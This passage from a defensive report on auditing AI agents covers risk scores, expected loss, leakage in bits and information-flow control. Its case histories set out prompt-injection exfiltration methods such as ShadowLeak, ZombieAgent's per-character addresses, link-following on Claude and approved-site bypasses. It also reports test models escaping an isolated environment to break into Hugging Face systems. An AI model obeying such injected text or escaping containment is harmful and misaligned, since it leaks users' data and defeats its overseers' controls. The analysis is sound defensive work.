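Dutta and Moharir filled in the inventory for 13 open-source agents and got a mean score of 53.5. AutoGPT, which has high autonomy and tools in the top risk tier, scored highest at 71.0 and was the only agent labelled High. The other 12 fell into the two middle categories, and none was labelled Critical or Low. These labels don't much help somebody choose which agents to review first. A simpler test in the same study, for high autonomy combined with high-risk tools, picked out seven of the 13.

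The study also used 52 risk scenarios, none of them attacks, such as an agent sending an email without approval. Dutta and Moharir checked whether their inventory had the fields a reviewer would need to notice each kind of risk. It did for every kind that applied, while an ordinary software inventory covered about a tenth of them. This shows that a list of software components is a poor guide to what an agent can do. The perfect result for their own inventory is less impressive because they chose both the fields and the scenarios.

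To test whether the tool could track changes, Dutta and Moharir altered the inventories in 33 ways, for example by adding tools, widening permissions or removing approval steps. The tool found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each. A yes/no checklist would have missed some of them, because widening a permission already marked "yes" doesn't change the answer.

The program found the changes by comparing two versions of the inventory. This required detailed records, but a firm could keep those without calculating a score. The program would also miss any change that nobody recorded in the inventory, such as one that arrived with a software update.

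Dutta and Moharir then scored the 13 agents again with a second formula that used different weights. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, where 1 means the orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, so both formulas ranked the agents by risk in broadly similar order. But only six of the 13 agents (46%) received the same label, such as Moderate or High, under both formulas. The correlation is also imprecise because there are so few agents, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 0.9.

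Even a perfect correlation would show only that the formulas were consistent with each other. Both use the same inventories, so an error in an inventory can affect both. If an inventory listed the mail assistant's web access as harmless because it is read-only, both formulas could rank the assistant too low, and their agreement would seem to confirm the ranking. To test whether the scores are related to harm, researchers would have to compare them with something outside the inventory, such as the losses each agent caused or how much an attacker stole through it. Dutta and Moharir did not do this, and they recommend the score for triage and for detecting changes, not for automated certification.

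Triage can tolerate a good deal of error. If the firm plans to review all 30 of its failing agents, a dangerous agent with too low a score waits longer for review, and the firm can leave it switched off in the meantime. A pass mark is riskier because an agent that wrongly passes goes straight into use.

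## The case for estimates in probabilities and quantities

Suppose the firm could restrict the mail assistant's web access to a short list of pages, at a cost of $15,000 a year in upkeep and slower replies. An assessor using a yes/no checklist might still answer "yes" to external communication, and one using a graded scale might lower the score by a point. Neither result helps the firm decide whether to spend the money, because it can't compare an unchanged "yes" or a one-point drop on an ordinal scale with $15,000. Supporters of quantitative estimates want audits to use units with a fixed meaning, such as dollars, probabilities, bits or hours, so that a firm can compare what a limit saves with what it costs.

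Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI developers in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Developers typically test a model for dangerous skills and add safeguards if it crosses a threshold. Because nobody measures the risk itself, nobody can know how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

### Expected loss

One method estimates what attacks will cost in an average year:

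> expected loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a framework for building such estimates. It divides losses into primary losses, such as staff time lost after an attack, and secondary losses caused by other people's reactions, such as fines. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) applies FAIR to AI systems and recommends estimating fines by studying how data protection authorities decide on penalties, instead of "blindly guessing".

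Suppose the mail assistant receives 200 hostile messages a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the firm $20,000. The expected loss is 200 × 0.01 × $20,000, or $40,000 a year. If the restriction on web access would prevent all of that loss, $15,000 is a good price for it.

The success rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. At 0.1% the expected loss is $4,000, and at 10% it is $400,000. The firm can still use the formula to find the success rate at which the restriction pays for itself, which is 0.375%, or about 1 message in 270. It then only needs to judge whether the true rate is above or below that.

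An average also doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. If each message independently has a 1% chance of causing a loss, the firm would lose nothing in 13% of years and at least $100,000 in about 5% of them. Value at risk, a measure from finance, describes bad years by giving the loss that a firm is expected to exceed in only a small share of all years.

Analysts usually give each input a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value from every range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The width of a range affects the average as well as the spread. Suppose the firm is 90% sure that the success rate lies between 0.1% and 10%, and thinks the true rate is as likely to be ten times higher than 1% as ten times lower. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale then gives an expected loss of about $105,000, not $40,000, because the high rates raise the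 average far more than the low rates reduce it.

### Estimates for AI systems, and the guesses inside them

Murray and colleagues used this approach to build nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The attackers in these models use AI as a tool, whereas an agent audit is about attackers who hijack somebody else's AI. Both kinds of analysis need estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much the victim loses.

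Murray and colleagues took figures for a world without useful AI from government agencies, police, security companies and the press. They relied on judgment to estimate the effect of AI. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. This took so long that the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts.

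In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected loss. However, in the ransomware scenario, where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the increase in total risk estimated by the humans was in places more than ten times that estimated by the simulated experts. In two scenarios AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which pulled down the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

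Critics of quantification can fairly say that precise figures like these hide guesses. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case. To calculate a risk score, they multiply five factors, including how often a threat arises and how severe the result would be, and divide by the effectiveness of the controls. They estimate effectiveness by simulating how a failure spreads and comparing the chance of catastrophe with and without the controls. For a warehouse robot, the controls cut that chance by about a third, to 51%. A safety engineer could use that figure if the simulation's assumptions hold. But the final risk score, 2,563,283, has no unit and depends on default values for the other factors. Karim and colleagues say it is suitable only for comparisons.

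Grades rest on guesses just as estimates do, but the guesses are harder to see in a grade. Two assessors who both rate a risk "medium" may mean quite different things. If one of them writes "1% of 200 messages", the other can object to the 1%. Murray and colleagues publish their numbers for this reason, hoping that experts will find exactly where they disagree. Showing the numbers behind an estimate makes it easier to correct, but someone still has to correct it, and a manager who sees only "$40,000" will not know that the figure could be off by a factor of ten.

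### Bounding the chance of a leak

An assessor can avoid some guesswork by calculating the highest probability consistent with what is known. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this before an agent takes an action.

In their example, an agent redacts a file, combines the result with a second file and sends it to an outside company. A classifier puts the chance that the first file contains sensitive data at 90% and the second at 20%. The redaction tool has failed 10% of the time. If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be 27.2%:

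> first file still sensitive after redaction: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
>
> either file sensitive: 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the redaction tool might fail on the kind of data that the first file contains. All of its failures could then involve sensitive files, which would raise the probability from 0.09 to 0.1. In the worst case, these failures also never coincide with a sensitive second file, so the two probabilities add up to 30%. A firm that blocked anything with a leak probability of 30% or more would block this email under the worst-case calculation but send it under the other.

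Solko-Breslin and colleagues also show that converting probabilities to yes/no answers too early can lead to mistakes. Suppose an agent is about to send out text based on two messages, one with a 45% chance of being confidential and the other with a 25% chance. A monitor that applies a 50% cutoff to each message classifies both as not confidential and lets the text go. Yet the chance that at least one message is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70%.

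The inputs to these estimates come from tests. If a redaction tool fails *k* times in *N* trials, a standard statistical formula gives an upper limit on its true failure rate. For example, if a tool has no failures in 100 independent trials, its failure rate is below 3% with 95% confidence.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security theory, measures how much an output reveals about a secret. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed starting from the attacker's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. The leakage, called min-entropy leakage, is

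> leakage in bits = log₂ (chance of a correct guess after seeing the output ÷ chance before)

An attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. If a system reveals the last digit, 1,000 possibilities remain and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Each leaked bit doubles the attacker's chance, so this tenfold increase means the system has leaked log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits.

Researchers had mostly used Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty. Smith showed that it can rank leaks in the wrong order. For example, suppose two programs each handle a random 64-bit secret. Program A reveals the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise reveals only that they are not all zero. Program B always reveals only the last nine bits. By Shannon's measure, A leaks about 8.2 bits and B leaks 9, so B looks worse. But an attacker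 who watches A learns the entire secret an eighth of the time, while one who watches B has a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing it, or about 1 in 36 quadrillion. Min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for A and 9 for B, which matches the danger much better.

The most useful result for an auditor is an upper limit on leakage. A system that can produce only *N* different outputs can leak at most log₂ *N* bits, because seeing the output can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the secret by at most *N*. The last digit of a PIN has ten possible values, so revealing it leaks at most about 3.3 bits. An agent that could request only one of 16 fixed pages would leak at most 4 bits through its choice of page. The mail assistant can write its own web addresses, and an address of 8,000 bytes can hold up to 64,000 bits. The cap of 10 requests an hour affects only how long it takes to steal more than that.

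Adding up the leaks from many requests gives a safe upper bound on the total, but the bound is sometimes very loose. Smith compares a system that tests whether a guess equals the secret with one that reports whether the guess is too high. Each answer leaks at most one bit in either system, but an attacker trying to find a four-digit PIN might need thousands of equality tests, while 14 well-chosen "too high?" questions are always enough. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* studies attackers who choose each question based on the previous answer, and computes their best strategy by working backward from the last question.

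Recent work has applied similar measures to language models, but to estimate how much a particular attacker learns, not the most any attacker could learn. In *SNEAK* (2026), one model reads another's message and assigns a probability to each word on a list of possible secrets. The leakage is the probability it gives the true secret, though a cleverer reader might infer more. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) tested seven language models and found that revealing a model's written reasoning, or the probabilities behind its word choices, leaked about half a bit more per query. This cut the typical number of attempts needed to make a model break its rules from thousands to tens. The study used a Shannon-type average, so Smith's warning about rare but total leaks applies to it.

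Bits also don't measure the value of leaked information. The one-bit answer to "is the firm about to be sold?" could be worth millions, while 64,000 bits of old delivery notices may be worth nothing. An assessor who reports leakage in bits still has to say which secrets could leak.

### Information-flow control for agents

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built to use this method. One label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and another lists who may read it. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a text that combines them.

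Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. A policy might forbid any important action that untrusted text could have influenced, or any message to someone who isn't authorised to read its contents. Under the second rule, the mail assistant could not put archive text into a web address, because the site's owner isn't authorised to read that text.

Strict labels make an agent less useful, since a single untrusted email can block everything the agent does after reading it. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model. A separate model with no tools reads the text and can return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. For example, the main model can receive a yes or no on whether an email asks for a meeting without processing the email itself. An attacker who controls the email can flip that answer, but can influence the main model by only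 one bit. That one bit can still be harmful if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

Costa and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs everyday tasks with prompt injections. The table shows successful attacks and the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. All the agents used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
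|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policy | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy stopped the attacks in both protected agents, and FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness in every area except travel. A firm can weigh these figures against its own losses, which it could not do with a label such as "strong mitigation". FIDES lost less usefulness with a better model, completing 68% of travel tasks when it ran on OpenAI's o1. However, Costa and colleagues left the fixed answer formats out of this test because few of the tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well the one-bit limit works in practice.

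AgentDojo counts each attack as a success or a failure, regardless of how much the attack achieves. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), another study of information-flow control, reports both the share of test runs with any leak and the share of sensitive items leaked. An agent that reveals one of ten secrets in every run scores 100% on the first measure and 10% on the second. The firm would want the share of runs if any leak triggers a legal duty to notify customers, and the share of items if its losses grow with each record leaked.

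### When attackers adapt

Attackers' choices are a more serious problem for expected loss than rough inputs. Two of its three factors, the number of attempts and the chance of success, depend on those choices, and attackers change their methods when a defence works.

Nasr and colleagues examined two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions in a model's input. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, the same rate as in the invented case, but attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. At 95%, the firm's estimated loss is $3.8 million a year, more than nine times the top of a range that already allowed for a tenfold error. The true loss would be smaller, because attackers would gain little by stealing the same archive 190 times. More recently, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task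 Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low attack success rates on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but their resistance also depends on how capable the attacker is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from a human competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then had groups of AI agents search for new attacks and share notes as they went. The agents found attacks that worked even against the most robust models, and every model's resistance fell significantly when the attacking agents were more capable. The experiment does not predict what would happen at a real firm, because the agents could see how the model responded to each attempt and their goals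 were harmless actions that a model has less reason to refuse. But it shows that there is no single attack success rate for a model that an assessor can put into the formula.

Statistical confidence limits don't solve this. In the test of Claude Code described earlier, none of 720 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If only the 72 underlying scenarios were independent, the limit would be about 4%. Neither limit applies to an attacker who uses a scenario outside those 72. The monitor that Solko-Breslin and colleagues built has a similar limitation. It allows failures to coincide in any pattern, but it assumes that attackers cannot make a tool fail more often. That assumption is reasonable for a redaction tool that sees only the firm's own files, but doubtful for one that reads strangers' emails.

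A ceiling in bits holds however the attacker behaves. An agent that can request only one of 16 pages leaks at most 4 bits per request, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The ceiling fails only if the assessor has missed an output. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not cover what an outsider could infer from the order in which an agent uses its tools, the timing of its actions or the size of its network messages. In the 16-page example, someone who can also observe when the agent makes its requests may learn more than 4 bits per request.

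Experiments also support limits that don't rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter in ordinary code that checked the model's responses let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This doesn't prove the filter is secure, and a different attacker might find a way round it.

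A cap on payments can also limit the possible loss. With the $50 refund cap mentioned earlier and 1,000 customers, an agent can lose no more than $50,000 in refunds, however often attackers succeed. When the maximum loss is below what the firm would accept, the firm doesn't need to predict how attackers will behave. The mail assistant's archive has no such cap, so the firm has to make some judgment about attackers before deciding whether to spend $15,000 on restricting web access. Not spending the money is justified only if the firm believes that fewer than 1 in 270 hostile messages will succeed. That may be true of copied attacks, but the results from Kurakin and colleagues suggest it is unlikely to hold for attackers who tune the message first.

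## Agents that may only fetch pages or reach approved services

All the calculations about the mail assistant so far are based on the assumption that a hostile email could get archive text out through a page request. If that were wrong, the firm would have no reason to spend $15,000 a year restricting web access, and an assessor could fairly write "no" beside external communication. Researchers have tried such attacks on several well-known products since 2025, and the vendors responded by narrowing what their agents could request. The record therefore covers what got through at several grades of partial web access.

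### Reading a page sends its address

The mail assistant's web access can leak data because every page request gives the site's owner the full address, including any data the assistant put in it. The page doesn't have to exist, since a site can return an error message for a made-up address and still log the request.

An agent may also make requests that people don't think of as page visits. OpenAI points out that loading an embedded image or previewing a link also sends an address, often in the background. Searching can have the same effect. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram showed that a hidden instruction in a PDF could make the agent in Notion, a note-taking product, put a confidential client list into a web search. The search tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, and Willison suggested removing its ability to accept addresses as a short-term fix.

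None of these agents needed a tool for sending things. An assessor who looked only for such a tool would have found nothing, and the AIVSS rating of 0 for read-only tools would have reinforced the mistake.

### ShadowLeak

In June 2025 Radware, a security company, reported a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail and the web at the same time. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email that made the agent find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox, then request a URL containing both. The user only had to ask for research on that day's emails. OpenAI later reproduced a message about staff restructuring that closely matches the one Radware published.

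At first, the agent refused plain instructions and sometimes searched for a suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware rewrote the email several times until the attack worked in every test. OpenAI reported that the message it reproduced worked half the time, but Radware had several variants, so the two figures may describe different emails. Either way, the agent's refusals depended on wording that the attacker could change, so an assessor could not have counted them as a limit on egress.

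ChatGPT restricted which sites it would load images from, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the pages that Deep Research opened. The requests also came from OpenAI's computers, so a company monitoring its own network would have seen nothing unusual.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 by letting ChatGPT open an address only exactly as somebody had supplied it, with nothing added to the end. Meta set two requirements for its hypothetical travel assistant, which may not write its own addresses and must get them from trusted sources. ChatGPT's new rule covered only the first, so a stranger's email could still supply the addresses.

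### ZombieAgent and the 37 addresses

Radware reported a way around OpenAI's rule on 26 September 2025 and published it in January 2026. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which a hostile email gave the agent 37 addresses on the attacker's site, one for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. The agent then spelled out the private text by opening the matching addresses one at a time. This obeyed the rule because the agent never altered an address.

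The rule had nevertheless reduced how much each request could reveal. With 37 possible outputs, the upper limit from the previous section is:

> log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits per request

An address that the agent writes itself can carry about 12,000 times as much. Under OpenAI's rule, a passage of 8,000 characters that once fitted into a single request would take 8,000 requests. But a nine-character name would take only nine, and a six-digit login code six. The rule therefore made it much harder to steal an archive but only slightly harder to steal a password.

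Requests can arrive out of order, which would scramble the text. Radware therefore supplied numbered copies of each address so that the attacker could put the characters back in sequence. Ten numbered copies of all 37 addresses make 370, which raises the theoretical maximum to 8.5 bits per request. But the number only gives a character's position, so each request still reveals at most 5.2 bits of the secret.

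An attacker who supplies the list of addresses also decides how long it is. With one address for every pair of characters, 1,369 in all, each request could carry 10.4 bits, and the nine-character name would need five requests instead of nine. The limit per request changes slowly with the length of the list, so cutting an agent's choices from 1,000 addresses to 10 lowers it only from about 10 bits to 3.3. A firm that wants to protect short secrets gains little by shortening the list unless it also controls who can see the requests.

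OpenAI fixed this flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Radware's report. Before the fix, an assessor could have understood the exact-address rule correctly, reasonably concluded that ChatGPT could no longer put private data into an address, and still missed that the data could leak.

### OpenAI's public-address check

OpenAI rejected the simple option of letting the agent open only well-known sites, for two reasons. Trusted sites can forward visitors elsewhere, as described earlier. People also visit far more sites than any list can hold, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless pages, and users would learn to click through the warnings.

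OpenAI checks the individual address instead. Its crawler explores the public web as a search engine does and builds an index of the addresses it finds, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can open an address automatically if it is already in the index. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), the agent can also open links that the user supplies directly. OpenAI applies the same check to both Deep Research's searches and its page visits, which covers the kind of leak that Raghuram found in Notion.

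The reasoning is sound, within limits, because an address that was public before the conversation is very unlikely to contain a secret from it. ShadowLeak's addresses would fail the check because the agent had just made them up. ZombieAgent's would also fail unless the attacker had first got all 37 into the index.

An attacker may still be able to leak data by having the agent fetch a different indexed page for each character. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a blog post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, notes that anyone with a largish website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for the letters and digits. A hostile message could tell the agent which page stands for which character. Rehberger had described this trick in 2023, and OpenAI's own technical paper acknowledges that it still applies. The check controls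 what an address contains, but the agent can still reveal data through which addresses it fetches.

Rehberger proposes that an agent should refuse to open the same address twice in a session, or should reuse a stored copy of the page for a few minutes. Either measure would prevent a word with a repeated letter from leaking intact. These measures would make an attack more awkward but would not stop the leak completely, and Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already uses them. He still calls the index check a significant improvement. He also worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about it, since an earlier version of the protection was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. An assessor therefore has to confirm that the check covers the product the firm uses.

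OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address. It doesn't promise that a page is truthful, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that the text is free of hostile instructions. The check wouldn't protect the mail assistant from an email that made it draft a misleading reply.

Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT's protections work well together. *The Framing Gap*, a study from August 2026, tested whether attacks could make tool-using agents reveal a secret they had orders to protect. Some attacks succeeded in up to 100% of trials against a model that the researchers reached through OpenAI's API, but the study reports no leaks in 48 valid trials of the ChatGPT product. If those trials were independent, the true leak rate for these attacks is below about 6% with 95% confidence. The researchers couldn't see inside the product and don't say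 which protection was responsible, so the result can't be credited to the index check. It does mean that an audit of a bare model may reveal little about a product built on it.

### Claude's web_fetch tool

Anthropic had built a stricter rule into Claude, its chatbot. The web_fetch tool could open an address only if the user had typed it or the search tool had returned it. Willison (2026) explains that ordinary software enforced this rule, so hostile text could not cause Claude to fetch an address with private data added to it. dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, notes that the tool used GET requests and could not submit anything.

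In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul reported that the rule had a gap, because Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website for an invented coffee shop, with pages that linked to further pages, one per letter. He used it to persuade Claude to navigate to the user's profile by following links that spelled it out. The site's log then contained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from its memories of past conversations. The site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked it in a browser would have seen nothing odd.

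Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it fixed it by stopping web_fetch from following links on the pages it fetches. This narrowed the agent's permission, but the agent could still read the web. Claude can presumably still choose among search results, which leaves a smaller version of the weakness Rehberger describes, though an attacker would first have to get suitable pages into those results.

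Paul's attack and ZombieAgent have the same cause. Both companies had stopped their agents from writing addresses, but a stranger could still write a set of addresses for the agent to choose from. An assessor who asked only whether the agent could compose an address would have correctly answered "no" and passed both products. The better question is whether anyone outside the firm can supply the addresses and see which one the agent picked.

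### Approved services

The mail assistant's firm is considering a different restriction, which would limit the assistant to a short list of approved pages. Codex and many other products offer something similar. Such a list works if no attacker can read what the agent sends to the approved destinations, but Willison has collected several cases in which an attacker could.

- **Claude Cowork**, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default send data only to listed sites. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that the list included Anthropic's own service for developers. An attacker can have an account there like anyone else, and the agent could deliver a victim's files to it.
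- **Antigravity**, Google's coding tool, restricted its browser to a list that included a site where anybody can create a page that logs incoming requests. PromptArmor reported this in November 2025.
- **Agentforce**, Salesforce's agent for sales and service, could load images only from approved sites. The registration of one of these had lapsed, so researchers from Noma Security bought the name and received customer data in their own logs.
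- **Copilot Cowork**, from Microsoft, could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox. The messages could contain images from outside sites, so opening one sent a request to the attacker. Willison discussed the case in May 2026.

These lists kept the agents away from most of the internet, but each failed because of one entry. A middle grade for "restricted to approved sites" would not have shown which entry was bad. An assessor has to check who else can receive data at each destination, who owns it now and whether it passes requests on. This is feasible for a dozen entries but a lot of work for a ready-made list of hundreds, and the answers can change when a registration lapses.

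Sometimes the approved service itself has a security flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had escaped an environment it described as highly isolated and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The environment allowed network access only for installing software packages, and the models reached the internet through that permitted service.

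### Moving to a flat "no"

In October 2026 OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. The models now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026). OpenAI cited as its reasons the current limits of alignment research (the effort to make models behave as intended), monitoring and internet infrastructure security (IANS, *Rogue AI threat*, 2026). It had previously relied on graded permissions in such settings, but replaced them with a prohibition once it doubted that it could keep the grades secure.

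The change doesn't apply to the ChatGPT that customers use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training, and that OpenAI deliberately tests them in ways it would not allow in a product. The threat is also different. An attacker who emails the mail assistant has to work through whatever the agent does with the message. A skilled model looking for a way out can probe the barrier itself, repeatedly, so a small opening is much more useful to it than to the attacker.

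Even a "no" on a checklist can be wrong, because it is a claim about how somebody has set up a system. OpenAI reported that in late July 2026 Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, found that a configuration mistake had given one of Irregular's test environments internet access, although the models' instructions said it had none. When OpenAI built its offline training environment, it had its own agents attack the barriers, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that they found holes. The assessor therefore has to test a "no" just as they would test a partial limit. A "no" is at least simpler to test, because any successful connection disproves it.

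OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at unusual risk that is stricter than the index check but less strict than blocking the web entirely. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live request leaves the company's network when the agent browses. The site's owner therefore doesn't learn what the agent asked for. A stored page may still contain hostile instructions, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that they could make an answer less accurate.

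Lockdown Mode separates reading web pages from sending requests to live sites, two capabilities that "web access" combines, and lets an audit answer "no" to the second. That answer is correct only if the store of saved pages never fetches a missing page on demand, since doing so would pass the agent's request on to the site. The setting leaves users with stale pages and missing features, so OpenAI doesn't recommend it for most of them. Willison welcomed it but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

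### Closer to "yes" than to "no"

An agent that can write its own addresses can use them to send data out, even if it may only fetch pages. The mail assistant can fetch any page, so it is in the same position as Deep Research before August 2025, and an assessor who answers "no" for external communication is wrong. Narrower permissions are harder to classify because they differ in who supplies the address and how many addresses the agent can choose from.

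| Web access | Who supplies the address | Most that one request can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Any page, as with the mail assistant | the agent | about 64,000 bits |
| Any address exactly as supplied | anyone whose text the agent reads | 5.2 bits with 37 addresses |
| Any address in a public index | anyone who has published pages | 5.2 bits with 37 addresses, about 10 with 1,000 |
| 16 pages chosen by the firm | the firm | 4 bits, and only to someone who can see the requests |
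| Stored copies only | whoever keeps the store | nothing to the site's owner |

Capacity drops most between the first two rows, yet ZombieAgent still succeeded in the second. A strict yes/no rule would have correctly warned of the risk there but missed the improvement. A graded score could have recorded the improvement, but a firm that read "limited" as "safe" would have lost its passwords. Calculating capacity in bits shows both the improvement and the remaining risk, provided that the assessor also considers the secret's length.

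If the attacker has enough published pages, the public index doesn't lower the ceiling on how much one request can reveal. It does make the attack harder to prepare, which affects how often attacks succeed. In the fourth row, the firm picks the pages, so a stranger who emails the mail assistant can't add any. The practical leak may be zero unless the stranger controls one of the 16 sites or can see its logs. That depends on the sites being secure, which a calculation in bits can't establish.

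These cases show that a given permission can let data leak, but not how likely an attack is, so the firm can't use them to estimate the success rate in the expected-loss formula. They were demonstrations by researchers, some from companies that sell protection, and researchers are more likely to publish an attack that worked than a month of failures. Criminals who succeed have no reason to publish, and a victim of ShadowLeak would have seen few signs of the attack.

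The firm can still use them to decide how to spend its $15,000. Limiting the agent to pages the firm has chosen, on sites where outsiders can't open accounts or set up forwarding, would stop every attack described here that relies on the attacker's own website. A list of popular sites might cost as much to maintain and still let text out. If the firm keeps open web access instead, only the cap of 10 requests an hour would limit how much text can leave.

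## What a rate limit protects and what it does not

A cap on requests slows a leak without stopping it, so its value depends on how much text a thief needs. The time a leak takes is roughly:

> hours to leak = characters in the secret ÷ (characters per request × requests per hour)

The mail assistant can make 10 requests an hour. As long as it can write its own web addresses, each request can carry about 8,000 characters, so an attacker could extract about 80,000 characters an hour. The limit therefore protects only the bulk of a large archive.

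If the firm adopted ChatGPT's exact-address rule, an attacker would have to spell out the text one character per request. A 40-character key, the kind of password programs use to identify themselves, would take 4 hours. A 10,000-character message would take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.

These figures assume that every request serves the attacker. A 42-day leak would be hard to sustain because the attacker would probably have to keep sending hostile emails, and the clerk might notice that the assistant had no requests left for its normal work. The clerk would have much less chance of noticing a 4-hour leak.

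### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | 40-character key | 10,000-character message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 character per request, 10 requests an hour, one session | 4 hours | 42 days |
| Cap lowered to 1 request an hour | 40 hours | 14 months |
| Cap raised to 100 requests an hour | 24 minutes | 4 days |
| 2 characters per request | 2 hours | 21 days |
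| 10 sessions at once, each with its own cap | 24 minutes | 4 days |
| 8,000 characters per request | 1 request | 2 requests |

Doubling the cap, the characters per request or the number of sessions halves the time a leak takes. The assumption about characters per request matters most, because the number can range from 1 to 8,000 depending on who writes the addresses. If the assistant can write its own, it can send out 8,000 characters an hour even under a cap of one request an hour, and the firm can't lower the cap far below 10 an hour without making web access useless.

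Once the firm has stopped the assistant from writing addresses, an attacker can't easily fit more into each request, since sending even three characters at a time requires a list of 50,653 addresses. The number of sessions is then the main concern. If the firm's software opens a new session for each email and counts requests separately in each one, an attacker who sends 100 emails gets 1,000 requests an hour. Each email could ask for a different part of the message, and the attacker would have all 10,000 characters in 10 hours. A single cap on requests across all sessions would prevent this.

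The thief may not need the whole message, either, because a language model can find the valuable part and send only that. If the message matters because it quotes a price of $48,500, five digits are enough, and they fit within the first hour's allowance. An assessor should therefore compare the rate limit with the size of the smallest piece worth stealing, rather than the size of the whole file.

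### The 1985 thresholds

Official auditors have tried grading leaks by speed before. In 1985 the US Department of Defense issued its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a standard for auditing computers that held classified data. It included guidance on covert channels, which programs can use to pass information in violation of a system's security rules.

The National Computer Security Center's *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*, a later companion to the criteria, describes a covert channel that uses the identification numbers of running programs. Many systems assigned these numbers in sequence. A program with access to secrets could start another program to signal 1, or start none to signal 0. A program without access could read the signal by starting one program before and one after, then checking whether their numbers were consecutive. The channel could carry 10 to 500 bits a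 second on most systems. An agent that leaks text through its choice of pages uses the same principle.

The 1985 criteria set three thresholds:

- **Above 100 bits a second**, a channel counted as high. Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal normally displayed it.
- **Below 1 bit a second**, a channel was acceptable in most settings, because removing every slow channel could be expensive and make the computer slower for everyone.
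- **Above 0.1 bits a second**, the system should be able to record the channel's use, where possible.

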